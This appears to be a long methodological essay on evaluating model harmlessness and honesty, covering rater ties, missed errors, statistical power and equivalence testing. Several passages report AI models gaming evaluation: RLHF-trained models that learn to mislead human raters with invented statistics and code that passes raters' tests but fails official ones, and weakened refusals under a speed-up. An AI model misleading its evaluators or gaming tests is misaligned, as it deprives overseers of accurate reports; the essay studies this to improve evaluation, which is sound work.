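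Emergent misalignment shows that the first step of the ceiling argument is a generalization about normally trained models. It probably holds for the two small models of 2023, whose training answers came from commercial assistants rather than a dataset of bad advice. The type of benign prompt also matters. Many of the questions in these experiments are about opinions, wishes or life advice, where a malicious model has many ways to do harm, but it would have few if the user wanted the code for a light red colour.

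### Harm labels and graded scores

OpenAI encountered the ceiling effect a year before Peng and colleagues did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback, using prompts that customers had submitted. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for their ability to spot harmful outputs. At first, the contractors judged whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

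The contractors then answered narrower yes-or-no questions about each output, such as whether it contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group, gave harmful advice, or encouraged violence or self-harm. These problems were too rare on customer prompts to show a statistically significant difference between the models. InstructGPT did better on a broader label for outputs that would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

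Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings, some of them toxic. They sampled evenly across levels of toxicity to see how the models responded to the worst openings. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful. So the models differed on at least one kind of harm, even though the labels on customer prompts could not show it. Rare failures can still matter in real traffic because the number of requests is far larger.

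A graded scale gives raters more than three options, but it does little to get around the ceiling if nearly all answers are harmless. If harmless answers get 5 points and harmful ones get 1, a model with a harm rate of 1% will average 4.96, and a model with twice that rate will average 4.92. The 0.04-point gap depends on the same few answers that would have decided a pairwise comparison.

Graded scores let raters use the middle of the scale for mild problems, such as a missing suggestion to see a doctor, which are probably more common than serious harm. Unlike a tie, the average score also shows whether both models did well or both did badly. But coarse scores can hide small differences, and a halo effect can bias scores as easily as votes.

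*HELM Instruct* used such a scale. Two groups of crowdworkers and two judge models scored four models' answers for harmlessness and four other qualities. Claude v1.3 had the highest average for harmlessness, but Stanford CRFM notes that it often won by a narrow margin. Not all the prompts were benign, since one of the seven sources in Stanford NLP's (2024) list of runs was a set of "red team" prompts from people trying to provoke bad behaviour. Another was the set of instructions Peng and colleagues had used.

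Averaging over all seven sources can hide a large difference on the risky one. If Claude v1.3 had scored one point higher than a rival on the red-team prompts and the same everywhere else, its overall lead would have been only 0.14 points.

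## Honesty when raters cannot check the answer

Two everyday answers often differ in honesty because one gets a date wrong, invents a source or sounds sure of a guess, and the other doesn't. If the rater doesn't notice, the vote is a tie. A tie on honesty can therefore hide a real difference, whereas everyday answers usually don't differ in harmlessness. The number of ties that arise this way depends on how often everyday answers contain errors, how many of those errors raters catch, and what "honesty" means, which the 2023 rating question left vague.

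### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

An answer is truthful if what it states is true. A model is honest if it states what it believes, where "believes" means roughly that something inside the model represents the statement as true. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. These properties can come apart, as three pairs of answers to the question about Tanzania's capital (Dodoma) illustrate:

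| The pair differs in | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | "Dodoma." | "Dar es Salaam", from a model that has learned nothing better |
| Honesty | "Dar es Salaam", from a model that has learned nothing better | "Dar es Salaam", from a model that has learned the right answer but gives the one the user seems to expect |
| Calibration | "Definitely Dar es Salaam." | "Possibly Dar es Salaam, but I'm not sure." |

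In the honesty pair, the two answers are identical, so no rater could tell them apart. In the calibration pair, both answers are wrong, but the second warns the user. Even there, a single answer is weak evidence of calibration, which can only be measured across many answers.

The honesty question that Peng and colleagues used covers truthfulness and part of calibration but leaves out belief, and it counts an innocent mistake as dishonesty. It also gives raters no rule for weighing truth against openness about uncertainty. If one answer makes a false claim with a warning and the other states a smaller false claim as fact, two careful raters could easily disagree. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this problem a year earlier by measuring only truthfulness. They counted made-up information in tasks with a limited set of facts to draw on, and used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common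 misconceptions.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how they handle uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer 52%. A rater who looked only for correct answers would see almost no difference between the models, even though o4-mini gave nearly three times as many incorrect answers.

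### How often everyday answers are wrong

SimpleQA is much harder than ordinary use, so its error rates say little about everyday answers. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that compares two versions of GPT-5, released in 2025, with two older models:

| Model | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Share of claims that are incorrect | Correct claims per answer |
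|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.8% | 4.5% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 11.6% | 9.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | 12.9% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 22.0% | 12.7% | 7.7 |

GPT-4o made about one incorrect claim per answer, including minor errors, and gpt-5-thinking made about one for every three answers. Even the lowest rate of major errors is several times the harm rate crowdworkers found on ordinary writing tasks, which was under 1%.

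These rates also limit what better raters could achieve. Suppose a perfect fact-checker compares gpt-5-main with GPT-4o, votes only on major errors, and calls the pair a tie if both answers or neither contain one. If the two models' errors are independent, exactly one answer will have a major error in 27% of pairs, and the other 73% will be ties. In practice the share of ties would probably be higher, because some questions are hard for both models. The trained annotators in *PRIMEAPE* voted for a tie on truthfulness in 72.4% of comparisons. That study used different models and prompts, but the similar figure is a reason not to treat a high tie rate on honesty as proof that raters missed anything.

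Ties on truthfulness should become more common as models improve. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reports that 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error, down from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. By the same calculation, a perfect fact-checker would distinguish these two models in only 12% of pairs. The rate for GPT-5 Thinking is higher here than in OpenAI's chart, so the tests evidently differed, and only rates from the same test can be safely compared.

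More recent figures are harder to use. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. But we can't tell from a relative reduction how many answers are still wrong. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers conversations that users had flagged. Users flag conversations because something seems wrong, so error rates in them would be higher than in ordinary use.

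### Errors that raters miss

The main experiments on what raters notice date from 2023 and 2024. They used models that are now obsolete, but their findings about people are still informative because people change more slowly than models.

Hosking and colleagues ran the most direct test. They had models write 1,500 texts, some under hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked each text for factual errors and had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a subset of 300 texts themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the texts:

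| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

With no instruction about style, crowdworkers reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. If two models had these error rates and their errors were independent, the researchers would find exactly one faulty answer in 32% of pairs and the crowdworkers in 8%, so most of the real differences would become ties.

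The crowdworkers also ranked the three styles in the wrong order, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. Missed errors can therefore bias the decisive votes as well as add ties, and a model could gain votes on honesty just by sounding more confident. The exact differences between styles are uncertain because the 300 texts covered five styles, with about 60 texts each. The researchers also didn't consider their own labels strictly unbiased. But neither problem could plausibly explain a gap as wide as 2.2% versus 24.6%.

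The crowdworkers may have been careless, since they earned £0.60 for each pair of texts and looking up every claim takes time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used more skilled raters and paid them more for correct judgments. They recruited 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about long passages, and ten students with Python experience to judge solutions to programming problems. Raters had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

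The study compared answers from small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this kind of training, developers reward a model for answers that people would approve of, usually as predicted by a second model trained on human judgments. Wen and colleagues used two such reward models for the passages, one based on judgments of similar answers and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the reward was for passing two simple tests, because raters tended to rely on simple tests. The raters accepted these shares of wrong answers as correct:

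| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but raters approved of their answers more often. After training on judgments of similar answers, raters were wrong about 58.5% of the answers they saw, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on questions with two options.

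The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics that raters found convincing, and they stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their faulty programs often passed every test the raters wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training.

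Raters put in at least as much effort after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead, its wrong answers misled raters far less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval. But raters had only three minutes to search passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. They also judged answers one at a time, and seeing a second answer that disagreed with the first might have alerted them to some of the errors.

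When developers use similar raters to train a model and to test it, training can remove the errors those raters would notice and leave the rest. This mechanism cannot directly explain the 2023 votes, because neither of Peng and colleagues' small models went through RLHF. It matters more for later commercial assistants, since many developers train on human preferences.

### Imitating a teacher's style

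Peng and colleagues trained their models on another model's answers, which can produce a similar effect. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 Mechanical Turk workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, with three ratings per prompt. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

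A test of factual knowledge, however, showed a large gap between the models. On Natural Questions, which asks for short facts found on Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31 and the imitation model with 13 billion parameters scored 15, down from 20 before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT. The imitation models did learn ChatGPT's style. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and the models learned to use lists where ChatGPT did. In one answer about machine learning, the imitation model followed ChatGPT's layout almost exactly, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

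This is weaker evidence about raters than it may seem, because they judged overall quality and their 255 prompts were not the questions in the factual test. The votes didn't reveal a large gap in knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how many false statements the raters read and missed. It does cast doubt on Peng and colleagues' conclusion, based on the same kind of vote, that their tuned model was comparable to GPT-4. Peng and colleagues also kept their programming prompts, whereas Gudibande and colleagues removed theirs because crowdworkers could not judge them reliably.

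*How Far Can Camels Go?* provides the closest thing to an independent check on the two 2023 models, because it trained new copies of LLaMA 7B on the same two sets of answers. On TruthfulQA, the copy trained on Alpaca's data answered 33.5% of questions truthfully and informatively, compared with 51.2% for the copy trained on GPT-4's answers. For truthfulness alone, the scores were 34.8% and 66.7%. Part of this gap came from caution, as the second copy gave uninformative answers to about 16% of questions and the first almost never did. The 2023 definition of honesty included admitting uncertainty, so this caution should have helped the GPT-4-tuned model, but the raters slightly favored Alpaca.

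Some of the honesty ties were probably correct. TruthfulQA consists of questions with tempting false answers, and few of the 252 everyday instructions are like that. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the two models scored almost the same, 41.6% and 42.2%, as expected, because both were fine-tuned from the same model and fine-tuning adds little knowledge. They may therefore often have been right or wrong together on plain factual questions. Other ties probably hid a difference in how the models handled things they did not know.

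Judge models can overlook differences in ability too. In the same study, GPT-4 compared various models' answers with those of text-davinci-003. It preferred the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model in 48.6% of comparisons, but those of a 65-billion-parameter model trained on human-written data in only 43.4%. Yet the larger model scored 60.4% on MMLU and the smaller one 44.8%, and human experts found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, GPT-4's preferences correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens (words or parts of words) in the answers.

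### What better checking would change

These experiments suggest that, on everyday prompts, better checking should turn some honesty ties into decisive votes but leave nearly all harmlessness ties as they are. A rater who looks up the capital of Tanzania can turn a tie on honesty into a vote for the model that said Dodoma. But a rater who researches two sensible lists of tips for a nervous student will still find neither one harmful. The exceptions on harmlessness are the few innocent questions with dangerous wrong answers, where a fact-checker might spot the danger.

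Some evidence suggests that better raters help. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, 18 researchers and students compared answers to 332 instructions, including the 252 that Peng and colleagues used, and were encouraged to use Google and other tools. Their judgments largely agreed with the benchmarks, unlike the votes of Gudibande and colleagues' crowdworkers. But they judged whether answers were acceptable and helpful, not whether they were honest, and the differences between some of the models were large.

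Checking every claim by hand is slow, so developers have started to use AI for it. According to Aigazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 using a grading model with web access. Such a grader can look up every claim in thousands of answers, which a crowdworker paid £0.60 will not do. It can also misread a web page or rely on a bad one, and if it resembles the model it is grading, the two may make the same mistakes. A sensible precaution is to have experts check a random sample of its verdicts, including answers in which it found no errors. Evaluators need the most help with subtle, misleading errors, but Wen and colleagues warned in 2024 that most research on using AI to help human evaluators had not tested it on such errors.

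Better fact-checking could raise or lower the total number of ties. Peng and colleagues' raters cast decisive votes on honesty 57% of the time. If each small model made factual errors in about 20% of its answers, like the models that Hosking and colleagues checked, errors could explain decisive votes on at most about 40% of the instructions. The small models may well have been less accurate, and a rater can also prefer the less wrong of two flawed answers. But some of the decisive votes were probably about style or helpfulness, and a careful fact-checker would call those ties.

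A better test would give the same pairs of answers to ordinary raters and to fact-checkers, then compare their votes pair by pair. If the argument is right, many honesty votes should change, some from ties to decisive votes and others from decisive votes to ties, and the new decisive votes should usually go to the more accurate answer. On harmlessness, few ties should become decisive votes.

### Tasks without facts and models with hidden beliefs

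Many everyday tasks involve no factual claims. A list of party themes or a user story for Gmail, for example, is neither true nor false. On such tasks, a tie on honesty usually means that the criterion doesn't apply, so better checking cannot break the tie.

This objection is correct, but it covers fewer tasks than it seems. The four models in OpenAI's chart averaged between 5.9 and 7.7 correct claims per answer, so a typical batch of ChatGPT answers contains plenty to check, even if some answers contain nothing. A road trip from San Diego to Los Angeles involves real places and distances, and the code for a light red colour is either right or wrong. A rewrite can also be wrong if it changes what the original said. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found that 5.0% of texts written without a style instruction misrepresented information from the request, while the researchers found 15.2%.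 The workers needed no outside knowledge to spot these errors, because the request was on the screen. A rater comparing two summaries may well miss the same kind of error and vote for a tie.

A more fundamental objection is that honesty in the strict sense depends on what a model believes, which nobody can tell from a single answer. Even a perfect fact-checker would treat a mistake and a lie alike if the words were the same. Looking inside the model is also difficult. Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect code with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. A similar method had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. But the probe did little better than chance on models that ordinary RLHF had taught to mislead raters.

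Better fact-checking therefore helps measure truthfulness and, to some extent, calibration, but not honesty. Evidence of dishonesty has to come from other sources, such as tests designed so that researchers know what information the model had, or signs of deception in records of real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers hallucinations and deceptive interactions with users in separate chapters. Peng and colleagues could have avoided much of the confusion by asking raters which answer was more accurate and, separately, which was more open about its uncertainty.

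## How many comparisons are needed when most are ties

Better raters and clearer questions would change some votes, but most harmlessness votes on everyday prompts would still, correctly, be ties. Only the few decisive votes provide evidence about which model is safer. When harm is rare, a test needs thousands of prompts to produce enough of these votes.

### Tests that leave out the ties

The sign test, a standard way to analyze votes like these, uses only the decisive ones. Its null hypothesis is that each decisive vote was equally likely to go to either model, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as the actual one. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A two-sided test counts lopsided splits in both directions, which makes sense when either model could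 be safer.

If all d decisive votes go to the same model, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^d, which is 0.0625 for five votes and 0.031 for six. A result therefore needs at least six decisive votes to be significant at the 0.05 level, no matter how many ties there are. Six, seven or eight decisive votes have to be unanimous, while nine can include one vote for the other model.

McNemar's test, from 1947, applies the same idea when each answer has its own label, such as harmful or harmless. The exact version is a sign test on the discordant pairs, which are the prompts where one model fails and the other does not. Prompts where both models fail or both succeed therefore do not affect the result.

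*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to check whether speeding up certain models by running fewer of their specialized subnetworks for each word also weakens their refusals. The researchers gave Qwen1.5-MoE 472 harmful requests, each with an instruction not to refuse, once with the speed-up and once without. The speed-up turned 101 safe answers into harmful ones. The net increase in harmful answers was 87, or 18.4 percentage points, so 14 answers must have changed from harmful to safe. The test leaves out the other 357 requests, and a split of 101 to 14 among the rest is almost impossible by chance.

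Discordant pairs alone do not show that two models differ. When the team ran an unchanged model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, twice on the same requests, 36 answers changed their label, 17 in one direction and 19 in the other.

For larger numbers of votes, a simple approximation is enough. If model A wins W_A comparisons and model B wins W_B, the result is significant when (W_A − W_B)/√(W_A + W_B) is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Wang (2025) shows in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that two other common methods give nearly the same answer: the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples prompts at random from the test set, and a standard error calculated from the differences on each prompt.

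The number of ties does not appear in the formula, but it affects the difference between the models' failure rates. If one model fails on nine prompts and the other on one different prompt, the p-value is 0.02 whether the test had 10 prompts or 10,000. The gap between the failure rates is 80 percentage points with 10 prompts and 0.08 percentage points with 10,000.

### Halving a rare harm

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose that model A gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and model B to 0.5%, that they fail independently of each other, and that raters recognize harm perfectly. The number of prompts needed for 80% power follows in four steps:

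1. Only A fails on 0.01 × 0.995 = 0.995% of prompts, and only B fails on 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.495%.
2. Discordant pairs therefore make up 1.49% of prompts, and A is the model that fails in 0.995/1.49 = 66.8% of them.
3. To tell 66.8% from the 50% of a fair coin, the test needs (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.668 × 0.332))² / (0.668 − 0.5)² ≈ 67 discordant pairs. The constant 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power.
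4. At 1.49 discordant pairs per 100 prompts, 67 pairs take 67/0.0149 ≈ 4,500 prompts.

The exact test needs roughly a tenth more. The same steps give these numbers for other harm rates:

| Harm rates of A and B | Discordant pairs needed | Prompts needed | Discordant pairs expected in 252 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 51 | 195 | 66 |
| 10% and 5% | 59 | 420 | 35 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 67 | 4,500 | 4 |
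| 0.1% and 0.05% | 68 | 45,500 | 0.4 |

In every row, A is twice as harmful as B, and the number of discordant pairs needed hardly changes. The number of prompts needed rises more than 200-fold because discordant pairs become rarer.

A test of the size that Peng and colleagues used would be large enough to detect a drop from 20% to 10%, but its power to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5% would be under 2%. Significance requires at least six discordant pairs. The test would have only an 18% chance of producing that many, and those pairs would usually not all favor the same model. A typical result would be three failures by A alone and one by B alone, with a p-value of 0.63. More than 98% of the comparisons would be ties and the difference would not be significant, although one model was twice as harmful as the other.

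*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) makes a similar calculation for studies of models that become misaligned after further training. Detecting a rise in the misalignment rate from 0.4% to 0.9% with 80% power takes roughly 4,000 independent replies per model. Published rates for open models are often below 1%, and many studies therefore report changes too small to detect reliably with the number of replies they collected.

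### What the same prompts save

The assumption of independent failures is pessimistic. If B fails only on prompts where A also fails, every discordant pair counts against A, and 80% power requires about 1,600 prompts instead of 4,500. Real models probably fall between these two cases, since a prompt that leads one model to a harmful answer is likely to be risky for another.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains this advantage in general terms. When two models answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). If the models tend to fail the same questions, the covariance is positive, and comparing them question by question is more precise than comparing two averages. Miller recommends this paired analysis wherever possible because it requires no extra data. When failures are independent, the covariance is zero and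 pairing has no benefit.

Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points with 80% power. The calculation assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but this gives a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 that Miller uses, and the correct answer is about 730. Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is still sensible for common failures, but a three-point difference would be enormous for harm rates near 1%.

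Collecting several answers to each question can also help, because a model may answer well once and badly the next time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to show a significant difference. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers lowers it further, to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the gain for rare harms could be quite different. Measuring how a model behaves across everyday requests still requires many different requests.

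### The 2023 votes again

Peng and colleagues reported 58.1% ties on harmlessness when they compared their two small models. With one vote for each of the 252 instructions, about 106 votes would have favored one model or the other. One model would have needed at least 64 of those votes for a significant result, leaving at most 42 for the other.

A split of 64 to 42 gives the leader 60% of the decisive votes but only 25% of all votes, compared with 17% for the other model. This lead looks small in a pie chart that is mostly ties, so a lead that the paper calls slight could still be statistically significant.

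Several people probably rated each pair of answers, and their votes are not independent, because people who read the same two answers often react to the same feature, such as an odd joke. With three votes per instruction, there would be about 317 decisive votes, and a sign test that treated them all as independent would require only 56% for one side. It is safer to combine the votes on each instruction into one verdict and run the test on the verdicts.

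A significant result would also be hard to interpret, because harm can explain only a small part of the decisive votes in that study. If Alpaca had a reliable lead, raters might have preferred its answers for reasons other than harm.

### From decisive votes to prompts

Lee gives a quick rule for planning a comparison. If the stronger model wins 50% + δ of the decisive votes, a test with 90% power needs about 2.63/δ² decisive votes. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of a 50-vote pilot, so δ is 0.06. The full test then needs about 731 decisive votes, more than most pairs on Chatbot Arena receive.

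The rule counts only decisive votes, so the number of comparisons depends on the tie rate. To collect 731 decisive votes, evaluators need about:

- 825 comparisons at 11.4% ties, the median in Lee's main Arena sample;
- 1,750 at 58.1%, the rate for harmlessness in 2023;
- 13,500 at 94.6%, the rate for safety in *PRIMEAPE*.

Counting each tie as half a vote for each model and putting the smaller margin into the same rule overestimates the number of prompts needed. In the example with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the margin becomes 0.25 percentage points and the rule gives about 420,000 prompts, but about 6,300 are enough for 90% power. The rule assumes that every vote varies as much as a coin toss, while a tie counted as half a vote does not vary at all. The larger number would be right if raters had no tie option and chose at random whenever they saw no difference.

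The pilot in Lee's example also gives only a rough estimate. With 50 votes, a result of 56% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 50% or 65%. At 65%, the test would need fewer than 120 decisive votes. Evaluators can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what size of difference would matter to them and planning the number of votes around it.

Lee concludes that inconclusive human evaluations often reflect too few judgments and do not show that the models are equal. On Chatbot Arena, the typical pair with a margin of ten points or less needed about 500 decisive votes. On BigCodeArena, where people judge programs they can run, 41% of pairs were that close, and the typical one needed about 1,400. The 1,400 figure is less reliable because Lee included pairs with as few as ten decisive votes, which makes their estimated margins very uncertain.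 But the main conclusion does not depend on these datasets, because smaller margins mathematically require more votes to detect.

### Comparing two models and bounding one

Even dedicated safety tests are often too small for comparisons. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often eight test suites would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The results for four of them, including the weakest and the strongest, were:

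| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

To reach 80% power, a suite would need about 3,700 prompts per model in a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, or 4,700 in a two-sided test. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites were large enough to detect a drop to 4%.

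The suites differ in this calculation only in their number of prompts. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and two of the suites do not measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test for needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The table therefore shows what tests of these sizes could detect, and a suite whose prompts provoke more failures would do better.

The 14.9% for 250 prompts and the figure of under 2% for 252 differ because they come from different tests. Kaur's figure matches a one-sided test with a normal approximation, under which three harmful answers against none would be significant. The exact two-sided test requires six against none. With so few failures, the approximation is too lenient, so the exact test is safer.

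A small test can still put a useful upper limit on one model's harm rate. If the harm rate is p and the model's answers are independent, the probability of no harmful answers to n prompts is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an evaluator who sees no harmful answers can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3/n. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If no answers are harmful, the upper limit is 1.2% for 252 prompts, 0.57% for 520 and 0.14% for 2,100.

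If a model gives no harmful responses on 299 prompts, that is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,500 prompts. A model is likely to pass the 299-prompt test only if its harm rate is far below 1%. At 0.5%, it has just a 22% chance. Clean results for two models on 252 prompts are not evidence that the models are equally safe, because one could still have a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.1%.

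Kaur also measures how strongly a clean result favors one harm rate over another by comparing how likely the result is under each. On 520 prompts, a clean result is 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. Even one harmful answer would favor the lower rate by about seven to one, because a model with a 1% rate should give about five. The same test provides little evidence about rarer harms, since a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

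For very rare harms, larger tests soon become impractical. To rule out a rate of 0.01% with a clean result, an evaluator needs about 30,000 prompts, and for 0.001%, about 300,000. Kaur argues that below some rate, developers should stop asking for larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence. These limits apply only to prompts like those in the test, so a clean result on everyday requests does not establish a limit on how often a model helps a determined attacker.

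### Prompts that resemble one another

These calculations treat every prompt as independent evidence. If a test contains ten versions of the same question about cleaning products, a model that fails one version will probably fail others, so those ten prompts provide less information than ten unrelated ones would.

Statisticians correct for correlated results within groups of prompts using the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. A test that would need 4,500 independent prompts needs about 15,300 when they are grouped this way.

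Real tests can have design effects at least this large. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Correcting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. Kaplan's experiments used six wordings of each question, and the similarity between the wordings multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three. Chatbot Arena hardly has this problem, since almost every vote on a given pair of models came from a different prompt, as Lee found.

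Sampling several answers to the same prompt causes the same difficulty. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. If the four cases are prompts, the failure rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. Users receive individual answers, but the card does not include the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. In one of the four cases, the model failed in about half of its answers. Reporting both the number of prompts with a harmful answer and the total number of harmful answers would have let readers calculate both rates.

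The original test for emergent misalignment is an extreme case, with only eight questions. It can produce thousands of answers, but Kaplan points out that there are still only eight independent questions. More answers make the estimated rates on those questions more precise, but they reveal little about how the model would answer a ninth.

### What false alarms cost

So far, we have assumed that raters recognize harm perfectly. Suppose instead that they wrongly call 2% of harmless answers harmful. A model with a true harm rate of 1% then appears to have a rate of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.98%, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% appears to have a rate of 2.49%. The gap hardly shrinks, but most of the answers marked as harmful are now false alarms, and their number varies by chance.

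If the models answer separate sets of prompts and raters record harm rates of p and q, the number of prompts per model for 80% power is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

With perfect raters, this gives 7.84 × 0.014875/0.005² ≈ 4,700 prompts per model. With false alarms, it gives 7.84 × 0.05319/0.0049² ≈ 17,400, nearly four times as many. Missed harm increases the number less. If raters overlooked half of the harmful answers but raised no false alarms, the test would need about 9,400 prompts per model. False alarms have the larger effect because when 99% of answers are harmless, even a small error rate on them produces more mistakes than a large error rate on the harmful 1%.

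Having several raters judge each answer can remove most false alarms. If three raters make independent mistakes and the majority decides, the false alarm rate falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and the test needs about 5,400 prompts per model. The total number of ratings stays close to 17,000, so this saves prompts but little labor. Majority voting fails if the raters share a misconception, such as thinking that a correct but alarming answer about a drug overdose is harmful.

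The 2023 study was much noisier than this. If 40% of the votes were decisive for reasons unrelated to harm and split evenly between the models, the test would need about 125,000 prompts to detect a half-point difference in harm. If those votes instead leaned towards one model, adding prompts would eventually make the lean statistically significant, and it would look like a difference in safety.

Kaplan, by contrast, found that the judge model caused only 2% to 16% of the variation in a comparison. Randomness in the tested models' answers caused most of the rest, so a better judge would have added little precision. But those models gave the desired answer about 63% to 96% of the time, so real failures were common. Better scoring is far more valuable when real failures are much rarer than false alarms.

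Evaluators can check for noise in their evaluations with a null test, Kaplan's term for comparing two sets of answers from the same model. Any systematic difference between the sets must be an error. In 40 such comparisons on questions about self-interest, two showed a significant difference, as expected at the 5% level. A similar check on harmlessness votes would be easy to run. If raters picked a winner in 40% of comparisons between two harmless answers from one model, a similar share of decisive votes between two models would not be evidence about harm.

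### Showing that two models are equally safe

To support a claim that two models are equally safe, evaluators need an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference between the models is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. A majority of ties is not enough, because the tie rate does not show which model won the remaining votes. A nonsignificant sign test is not enough either, because a small test gives that result for almost any pair of models.

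The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the evaluator concludes that the models are equivalent to within that margin. If part of it lies outside, the result is inconclusive. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the evaluator tests each end of the margin separately at the 5% level.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a margin of three percentage points to test SafeStart, a repair for the weakened refusals. SafeStart runs the full model for the prompt and the first eight words or word pieces of the answer, then switches to the faster version. Across three models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by 0.4 points compared with the original models, with a 90% interval from −0.6 to 1.6. A second judge model put the increase at 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.8. Both intervals lie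 within the margin, but the second excludes zero. According to the second judge, then, the repaired models were probably slightly more harmful than the originals, by an amount the team had decided to tolerate.

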